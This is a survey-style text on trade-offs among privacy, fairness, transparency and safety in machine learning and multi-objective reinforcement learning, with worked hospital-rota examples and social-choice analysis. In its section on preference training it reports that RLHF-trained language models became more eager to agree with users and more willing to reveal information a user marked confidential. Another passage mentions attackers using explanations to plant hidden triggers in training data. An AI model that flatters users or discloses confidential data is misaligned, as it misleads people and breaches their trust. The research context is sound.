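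Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups in several kinds of classifier, and attributed this to clipping and noise. A gender classifier was less accurate on photographs of black faces than of white ones, and private training widened the gap. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which private training cut accuracy by 0.07 on well-represented classes and by 0.68 on an underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, the minority didn't always lose more accuracy, and the paper suggests that the type of model and the complexity of each group's data also matter.

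The gap also depends on the method. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), PATE, a private method that trains several "teacher" models, produced smaller disparities than adding noise to gradients did at similar levels of privacy. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) relates the trade-off to the sizes and frequencies of subpopulations in a theoretical account that applies to any type of model.

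More recent measurements confirm that the result varies from case to case. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) trained classifiers on five datasets with privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10 and measured the gap in favourable decisions between groups. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records, the gap was 0.24 under strong privacy and 0.07 at a budget of 10. On Adult, a set of census records, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.22. This gap is a poor measure of the harm from noise, because entirely random decisions serve everybody badly but have no gap between groups on average.

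In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) examined accuracy and privacy separately for each subgroup. They attacked classifiers with *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. One attack trains extra models with and without the record, then checks which ones the target classifier resembles more. The risk score averages the attack's success rates for people inside and outside the training data, so random guessing scores 0.5.

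In experiments, differential privacy reliably lowered the privacy risk, but accuracy fell almost to chance in some subgroups, often underrepresented ones. The five fairness methods tested did not raise the privacy risk across the board, even though a classifier that pays more attention to a few people may memorise them. Their effect depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the method used.

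These studies all concern classifiers, but methods for training policies privately also add noise to gradients or counts, so a privately trained agent could well give worse treatment to groups of patients that are rare in its data. The agent can partly make up for this by collecting more data about these groups, but it then has to experiment more on the patients it has the least data on.

Before the 2020 United States census, the Census Bureau tested its new privacy method on records from the 2010 census. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that the method lowered the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average. Random noise would raise some figures and lower others, so an average fall of this size probably came from later processing of the noisy counts. Statisticians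 can correct that processing without weakening the privacy guarantee. If such errors reached the official figures, a small community could lose the funding for a road or a school.

### Data needed to detect unfairness

An organisation needs to know who is a man and who is a woman to check whether it treats the two equally. Jagielski and colleagues started from cases where the law forbids racial discrimination but restricts collecting data on race. Datta and colleagues give the example of American credit regulations that generally bar lenders from collecting demographic data in connection with a loan. This makes it hard for lenders who comply to check their own decisions for discrimination.

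Differential privacy helps when someone may hold the data but must not reveal information about individuals. If a company hires 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, adding noise of about 1 to each count barely obscures the ten-point gap. In a group of only five people, the same noise amounts to 20 percentage points, enough to hide a gap of that size. Jagielski and colleagues found that the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and privacy can be milder if the classifier may use group membership when it makes a decision. A rule against using that attribute can therefore make fairness harder to combine with accuracy and privacy.

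### When privacy and fairness coincide

Hiding a person's group from the program that makes the decision can have the opposite effect from adding noise in training. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a robot had to deliver a confidential document to one of two equally distant human resources offices. A pretrained vision-language model, which processes images and text, chose the route. One office belonged to Tom, described as 25 and Asian, and the other to Mary, described as 55 and American. Over 100 runs with each of three OpenAI models, the robot consistently went to Mary, so she got all the work.

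The researchers then added random noise to the age, gender and race that the models received. As the noise increased, the models divided the work more evenly. Suppose a filter sometimes swaps two people's descriptions, and the model always picks the person described as Mary. With a privacy budget of 3, the filter swaps the descriptions about 5% of the time, so the real Mary gets 95% of the deliveries. With a budget of 0.1, it swaps them about 47.5% of the time, and she gets 52.5%.

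Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the disparity that falls as the budget gets smaller. The bound has a second term that depends on the attribute and on how the designer measures burdens, so even the strongest noise may not bring the bound to zero. The proof assumes that the other information in the request is independent of the sensitive attributes. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption mild, but it is unlikely to hold in a hospital, where requests to avoid nights are a good clue to who is ill. If the assumption holds, deleting the names and ages would probably work as well as randomising them.

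The experiment used one pair of people, and its models had not been trained by reinforcement learning for this task. Its result is consistent with the findings about small groups, because the noise here hides a fact that shouldn't affect the decision, while noise in training hides facts that the program needs.

Cundy and Ermon prove a closer link for reinforcement learning. In one-step episodes, limiting the mutual information between the action and a sensitive variable is the same as imposing a general form of demographic parity. Zero mutual information means that an observer learns nothing about the variable from the action. This happens exactly when the action is independent of the variable, so that each group gets each action at the same rate.

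Privacy and fairness agree only if demographic parity is the right kind of fairness. If the sensitive variable is illness, fair treatment probably means giving ill nurses lighter shifts, but zero leakage means they can't get light shifts more often than others. Suppose 10 of 100 nurses are ill and the hospital insists on light shifts for all of them. If 20 nurses get light shifts, half of those nurses are ill. If 55 get them, the share is 18%, and a light shift reveals nothing about illness only if all 100 get one. The hospital can measure this trade-off and spend money to reduce it. Cundy and Ermon suggest that an agent could buy equipment that lets people work regardless of their medical condition, much as their virtual assistant bought a VPN.

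The equivalence also fails over several steps. Suppose a coin toss gives each nurse in one group either two light shifts or none over two days, while each nurse in another group always gets exactly one, in random order. On each day, a nurse in either group has an even chance of a light shift, so no single shift reveals the nurse's group. The two shifts together reveal it with certainty, and only nurses in the first group risk getting no light shift. Cundy and Ermon say it is unclear whether their constraint makes sense as a notion of fairness for sequences of decisions.

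### The records that a fair agent keeps

Vamplew and Foale showed that an agent with an augmented state needs to know its past rewards for as long as it operates. They don't discuss privacy, but this requirement conflicts with it when each component of the reward belongs to one person, because the sum of past rewards is then a record about that person. For example, an agent that balances how often it has met each nurse's medical needs has to remember what those needs were, or at least how often it met them.

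A two-step example can be used to calculate how much protecting the record of past payments lowers the score. One of two workers, chosen at random, gets the first payment of 4. The agent then chooses who gets the second, and the score is the lower of the two workers' totals. Suppose the agent sees only a randomised record of who was paid first and gives the second payment to the worker it lists as unpaid. The score is 4 if the record is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In an extended version of the example, the agent can also take a safe route that pays both workers 3 whatever happened before.

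| Privacy budget for the record | Chance that the record is correct | Average score | Best score with the safe route available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| no noise | 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Below a budget of about 1.1, the agent does better by taking the safe route and keeping no record. The conflict is therefore a trade-off when every episode has to be fair. If the employer judges fairness by long-run averages, the conflict disappears in this example, because tossing a coin then works as well as keeping a record. A hospital can also limit the loss of privacy by deleting the tallies at the end of each month, provided that it doesn't want to make up for one month's unfairness in the next.

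### Explanations that give away data

Explanations may reveal private information. Datta and colleagues list several ways attackers have exploited this in classifiers. Explanations that show how much each input mattered make membership inference easier. *Counterfactual* explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with 2,000 euros more income", help an attacker copy the model. If the decision rule is a straight line in two input variables, two such explanations with different inputs are enough to reconstruct it.

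Simple models are no safer in this respect. A thesis by Ferry shows that the structure of a published interpretable model can be used to reconstruct a probabilistic version of its training data. If the hospital's posted decision tree shows that all three nurses over 60 on the night team had fallen ill, anyone who knows the team can work out who they are. Ferry also shows that information about a model's fairness helps an attacker to recover sensitive attributes. Suppose a company hires two of four applicants, and an outsider knows that two are men and two are women, but not which. The outsider has six possible combinations to consider. If the company announces that it hired men and women at equal rates, only four remain.

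Differential privacy can resolve part of this conflict. If the hospital trains its policy this way, the guarantee that protects the old records also covers any explanation computed from that policy and the nurse's own case. It doesn't cover facts about colleagues now on the ward, which may be what the nurse wants to know. For example, "You are working on Christmas Eve because the only other qualified nurse is on sick leave" explains the schedule well but breaches the colleague's confidence.

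Multi-objective methods can make this worse. A breakdown with one bar for staffing and one for evenness reveals little about anyone. If each nurse has her own component, as the fairness methods require, the breakdown names every colleague and shows how a decision affects them. The agent could merge the bars for everyone except the nurse who asked. She could then check how the decision affected her, but she couldn't verify the agent's account of how it treated the others.

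### One reader but not another

Sometimes a plan has to be clear to one observer and obscure to another. For example, nurses should know which bed a delivery robot is heading for, but perhaps visitors should not. If both groups see and know the same things, this is logically impossible, because visitors can work out whatever nurses can. Cundy and Ermon describe earlier work by Strouse and colleagues in which one term in the training objective makes an agent share or hide its goal, depending only on the term's sign.

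The conflict disappears if the intended reader has extra knowledge. Suppose the robot shows a blue or a green light, and the staff learn each morning which colour means the left-hand bed. If the hospital picks the code by tossing a coin, the nurses can tell from the light where the robot is going, while a visitor who sees one trip learns nothing from it. A visitor who watches where the robot goes can soon work out the day's code, so the destination stays private only until the robot turns. For the rota, the equivalent is a private letter to each nurse, which works as long as nurses don't compare letters.

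### Readable and fair

Transparency usually helps people find unfairness, but a policy simple enough to read may leave out a distinction that fairness requires. Suppose a short decision tree gives every nurse six nights a month. Nights then make up 30% of the shifts for a nurse who works 20 and 60% for a part-timer who works 10. Adding a question about contracted hours would fix this but make the tree slightly longer. The hospital can measure this trade-off by comparing trees of different sizes. But a part-timer can read the short tree and see why it is unfair.

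Explanations of complicated models are less dependable. Datta and colleagues cite work showing that developers can train a model to discriminate without standard explanation tools detecting it. They also report that such tools can be less accurate for some subpopulations than for others. Both problems concern explanations that approximate a model from outside. Reward bars are harder to fake in this way because they come from the numbers the agent uses to choose its actions, but they show discrimination only if the designer included an objective that measures it.

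### Safety against the other three

A limit on average harm allows a policy to put all the risk on one group. Suppose a delivery robot serves two wards equally often. As before, a slow trip earns 6 and causes no harm, a fast trip causes an expected harm of 0.2, and the limit is 0.05 per trip. A fast trip now earns 12 in the first ward and 8 in the second. The best policy goes fast on half the trips to the first ward and never in the second, for an average reward of 7.5. If both wards must bear the same risk, the robot goes fast on a quarter of the trips to each and earns an average of 7. Making the risk fair therefore lowers the average reward by 0.5 but leaves the average harm unchanged.

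Safety and fairness conflict more directly when data are scarce. After 300 trips without an accident, a designer can rule out accident risks above about 1% per trip with 95% confidence. After 30,000 such trips, that limit falls to about 0.01%. A cautious agent will therefore serve a small group with fewer trips more slowly than a large one, even if both are equally safe. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, but this takes longer for the small group.

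Cundy and Ermon's particle experiment resembles a conflict between safety and privacy. When the agent had to hide one coordinate, the particle strayed much further from the centre in that direction, because a push that corrects an error also reveals it. They call this trade-off unavoidable in that environment. If there were a wall away from the centre, the agent would have to choose between hitting it and revealing the coordinate. Measuring safety can also intrude on privacy. In a home, the thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors that robots need for some rewards would also record the people who live there.

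Transparency can both help and harm safety. A policy small enough for a computer to check is easier to prove safe. But Datta and colleagues report that attackers have used explanations to plant hidden triggers in training data and to get past systems that verify a person's identity. Publishing exactly when a shield intervenes could also help someone force it to intervene. Giving inspectors the details and the public a summary eases this conflict, since the two groups need different information.

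### Side effects of preference training

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports an early measurement of how training language models for one set of goals affects several others. The study used four models, now several generations old, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through either PPO or DPO.

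| Measure | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower |
| Leakage of private information | 12% higher |
| Toxic language | almost none |

Most of the rise in stereotyping and of the loss in truthfulness came from the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning. The extra privacy leakage came mainly from PPO and DPO. A fairness reward added to the last stage would therefore have had to undo damage from the imitation stage.

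The gain in ethics and the loss in fairness may also both come from the models becoming more inclined to say yes. In the ethics test, the researchers described 983 immoral actions and asked whether each was against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. In the stereotype test, they asked whether the model agreed with biased statements, and counted every "yes" as bias. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more eager to agree with users, but they use this to explain only the stereotype results. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement came from better moral judgment.

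The privacy test came closer to measuring a real conflict between helpfulness and privacy. A user told the model some personal information, stressed that it was confidential and then asked the model to reveal it. Li and colleagues think that comparisons rewarding helpfulness taught the models to comply. If so, the conflict comes partly from the training data, and developers could reduce it by adding comparisons in which people prefer the answer that withholds the information.

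## Who sets the weights and the limits

When two requirements trade off, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. A vector reward postpones that decision. For example, it records that rota policy A fills 100 shifts with a gap of eight nights, while policy B fills 96 with a gap of two. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice of a policy from the Pareto-optimal set "fundamentally underdetermined". The earlier choice of what to count is also a value judgement.

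### Three ways to supply the judgement

The designer can fix a utility function before training. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, imagine a self-driving car whose passenger has little money, a bad back and plenty of time. The weights are 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for saving money and 0.4 for comfort. At a speed bump, the rewards for these objectives, in the same order, are (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) for braking and (5, −0.2, −1) for accelerating. Braking therefore has the higher weighted total, 1 against 0. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, accelerating would have the higher total, 1.12 against 0.67. This approach needs only one policy, but a designer who sets the weights at the factory has to guess what future passengers will prefer.

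Alternatively, the agent learns a set of policies, and a decision-maker picks one by judging their actual results rather than abstract weights. Deschamps and colleagues point out that this is hard with more than three objectives, because the options are then hard to see on a chart.

The third way is to infer her preferences from her answers to questions. Software can also infer them from her behaviour, but Mannion and colleagues consider demonstrations tedious for people and note that they require expertise in the task. Deschamps and colleagues add that what people do can differ from what they really want.

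### Twenty questions about traffic

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tried out such questions with the city of Amsterdam. They simulated two hours of rush hour in one of its busiest areas under 256 traffic-control settings, ten times each. Eleven objectives covered delays and queues in different directions and for different road users. After the team removed every setting that another one dominated, 75 remained. (No agent had learned these settings, but choosing among learned policies poses the same problem.)

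Comparing every pair would take 2,775 questions. The pairwise method took about 20:

1. The software shows an expert two results, and she picks the one she prefers.
2. It fits a *Gaussian process* to her answers. This statistical model gives every possible result an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. It allows for inconsistent answers. For example, if two results differ in utility by 0.1 and her judgement of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the better one 76% of the time.
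3. It adds imaginary answers in which each result beats the worst conceivable one and loses to the best, because utility should rise with every objective.
4. It selects the result with the largest expected improvement on the best so far. This may be one with a high estimate or one about which the model is very unsure.
5. The expert compares the new result with her previous winner, and the process repeats until she is satisfied.

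The model starts from the assumption that all objectives matter equally. In simulations, this assumption helped the model at first but later hindered it, so the team dropped it after five questions. An expert who stops early may therefore get a result that partly reflects the designers' default.

In a second version, the expert inserts each new result into a ranked list. Two experts from the city tried both versions.

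| | Expert 1 (pairs first) | Expert 2 (ranking first) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with pairs | 22 | 20 |
| Questions with ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time with pairs | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time with ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when they ranked the results, but different settings when they compared pairs. So at least one of them chose different settings for the same problem depending on the method. Nobody knows the experts' true utilities, so the study can't show which setting was better. Ranking had clearly outperformed the other methods in simulations, but all the methods did about equally well in a separate test where 50 people spent a minute on each method choosing job offers for an imaginary person.

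### The Moral Machine

Two municipal experts can't represent everyone affected by traffic. On the Moral Machine website, millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car, such as the death of several young passengers or of two elderly pedestrians. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that learns their preferences and combines them to resolve new dilemmas.

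The survey can supply relative weights for the features it varied, such as the ages of the victims. It doesn't measure how much privacy is worth giving up to fill a night shift. Its participants were also volunteers, and they compared outcomes in which deaths were certain, while a real car's decisions mostly involve small risks. Mannion and colleagues caution that results from surveys designed for specific problems may not carry over to the real world.

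Averaging people's answers can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Noothigattu and colleagues represented each person's preferences as a list of weights and averaged the lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and only the direction of the average arrow affects decisions. If the minority makes up 30% of the population and the two arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree on half of all cases, and the minority gets its way in 26% of those. If the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree on 83% of cases, and the minority gets its way in only 13% of those.

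The majority can do even better by exaggerating. Suppose its true arrow is (1, 0) and the minority's is (0, 1). If the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), the average is

$$0.7 \times (0.90, -0.43) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) \approx (0.63, 0)$$

which points exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever both groups settle on fixed reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Following one randomly chosen person would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it could also put an extremist in charge. They suggest that people should discuss such questions as well as vote on them.

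The same problem is harder to see in language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions a standard reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers few people strongly dislike. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences. The ranking can also miss how strongly people feel. If each person compares two answers once, a 50–50 split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart under mild assumptions.

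### Many stakeholders, many objectives

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* that separate objectives suit a society whose members disagree. A designer can give each value its own objective, or give each stakeholder an objective and combine these with a welfare function such as the Gini function. In their most ambitious design, each objective represents a value, each stakeholder has their own utility function over the objectives, and a welfare function combines the stakeholders' utilities.

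They knew of no agent built this way. Most algorithms are efficient with only two to four objectives. One well-known theory of human values lists ten, and a hospital may have hundreds of nurses. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that clusters people by their value systems, which could replace hundreds of utility functions with a handful. Someone would still have to choose between the clusters. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues expect that a utility function fixed in advance would probably represent average views and neglect minorities. Stakeholders could vote on the learned policies instead, but voting also has limits.

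### What voting can't do

Suppose three equally large groups rank a well-staffed rota, an even one and a private one.

- Managers: well-staffed, even, private
- Night nurses: even, private, well-staffed
- Chronically ill nurses: private, well-staffed, even

Two of the three groups prefer the well-staffed rota to the even one, two prefer the even one to the private one, and two prefer the private one to the well-staffed one. Each rota therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. If the hospital first votes between well-staffed and even, and then between the winner and private, the private rota wins. If it starts with even against private, the well-staffed rota wins. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore decide the result.

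In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a rule that turns the rankings of a finite number of people into a group ranking:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
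- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* how the group ranks two alternatives depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow's theorem states that with more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five.

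The first condition is sometimes stronger than a hospital needs. Suppose the hospital chooses between A, B and a third policy that fills 90 shifts with no gap, and everyone judges the policies by a weighted sum. A voter ranks A above B only if her weight on staffing is more than 0.6, and the third policy above B only if that weight is less than 0.25. Her weight can't be both, so nobody ranks B last, and the three policies can't form a cycle unless somebody does. With three or more objectives, a cycle can form even if everyone uses a weighted sum.

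Using scores relaxes a different assumption, Arrow's requirement that the rule use only the order of each person's preferences. He imposed it because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of preferences between people. If the hospital can compare strengths, it can add up everyone's scores and rank policies by the total. This rule works for any set of scores, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two policies using only their scores.

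The weak point of adding different groups' scores is the assumption that the scores are comparable. Suppose managers weight staffing at 0.8 and evenness at 0.2, and nurses do the reverse. Policy A scores 78.4 with managers and 13.6 with nurses, while policy B scores 76.4 and 17.6, so B has the higher total, 94 to 92. If managers had used a scale three times as long, A would have the higher total, 248.8 to 246.8, although nobody's preferences had changed.

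The hospital could rescale each group's scores so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. If A and B are the only policies, they tie at 1 point each. Suppose the hospital adds policy C, which fills 95 shifts with a gap of five nights. C becomes the managers' worst option, which raises their score for B to 0.41. B now wins by 1.41 to 1, even though nobody would choose C, so rescaling has brought back the dependence on irrelevant alternatives. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't solve this problem either, because it doesn't supply the weights.

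### Rights and duties

A nurse may object that her illness is nobody else's business and that her privacy shouldn't be weighed against other goals. Some requirements are rights or legal duties, and a right offers little protection if it gives way whenever enough people benefit. Voting doesn't answer this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Arrow's framework, weak Pareto makes rights irrelevant when everyone prefers the same alternative. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this condition, together with an unrestricted domain, conflicts with giving each person a private sphere in which her preference prevails.

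Defenders of multi-objective methods can reply that limits and priority orders exist for this purpose. If the hospital limits what the rota may reveal about each nurse, no number of filled shifts can justify an exception. The limit has to apply to the leakage about each nurse, not to the average across nurses.

But someone still has to set the limit. The delivery robot's owner allowed an expected harm of 0.05 per trip, instead of zero, to gain one extra point of reward. A limit of zero may be impractical if it means giving every nurse light shifts. A law may set the limit instead, but a ban on disclosing medical data is unlikely to specify how many bits of leakage count as disclosure.

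A limit requires people to decide once how much loss of safety, fairness, privacy or transparency is acceptable, whereas a weight lets the agent accept further losses whenever the gain is large enough. The operator can't use good business as a reason to exceed the limit, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to set it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how the people affected could set the limits themselves. Each person scores the options and says which ones she finds acceptable. The procedure returns a list of permissible options, which may be empty, and someone chooses from it later. One of the paper's rules gives a minority blocking power in proportion to its size. Suppose 100 employees consider ten policies. If 30 of them find a policy unacceptable and agree that the same eight policies are better, they can block it however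 the other 70 vote.

The rule can also show which group is responsible for each exclusion. This makes the decision accountable, but if the group blocked the least private policy, the list of objectors might reveal who is ill. The hospital would have to choose among the voting rules, too. Dong and colleagues accept, for example, that the share of people who must approve an option depends on the application.

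### Virtues instead of rules

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules written in advance are brittle in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit it. They would rather have agents acquire virtues, meaning dispositions such as honesty that persist when incentives or partners change. They recommend testing for this by changing the incentives and checking whether the agent behaves as before.

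Their proposals still allow vector rewards, with one component per virtue, and strict limits, which a "deontic guard" enforces before the agent considers anything else. They also discuss an existing method that subtracts a penalty when the agent's action probabilities differ from those of a virtuous model policy. Someone must still write the model policy and choose the size of the penalty.

Such a penalty also doesn't guarantee a stable disposition. Suppose the delivery robot's model policy always goes slowly, and the penalty is 8 times the square of the probability of going fast. A fast trip earns 4 more than a slow one, so the robot does best by going fast 25% of the time. If that difference rose to 8 and the owner retrained the robot, it would go fast 50% of the time. A limit of 0.05 on expected harm would keep the robot going fast 25% of the time in both cases. Ghasemi and Crowley present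 their plan as a research agenda rather than a tested system, and ask whether agents can avoid ultimately reducing all ethical guidance to one scalar reward.

### Making the choice accountable

A hospital can let other people check how it chose its weights, although no calculation can prove that the weights are right. To allow this check, it can record the objectives and their units, the utility function, whether that function applies to averages or to single months, the limits, and who approved each.

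The hospital should also publish the policies it rejected. Staff who can compare policy B with the rejected policy A can see that the hospital accepted four fewer filled shifts to narrow the gap by six nights. Under a weighted sum, this choice implies a weight on staffing of no more than 0.6. If a later decision implied 0.8, the hospital would have to explain what had changed. The record should also include the range of weights used in training, because that range limits which policies the hospital could have found.

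Weights and limits also need revising. Mannion and colleagues give new legislation and the COVID-19 pandemic as reasons for an agent to change its priorities, and suggest switching between stored policies. In a pandemic, the hospital might use policy A for three months and then return to B. Switching this quickly also makes it easy to relax a limit without anyone noticing, so each change needs a recorded date and reason, and preferably an expiry date.

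A stored set of policies is less useful when a new law or a change in public opinion adds an objective. Deschamps and colleagues knew of no work on reward vectors that can gain new objectives. The hospital could test its stored policies against the new objective, but the agent would have learned all of them without it.
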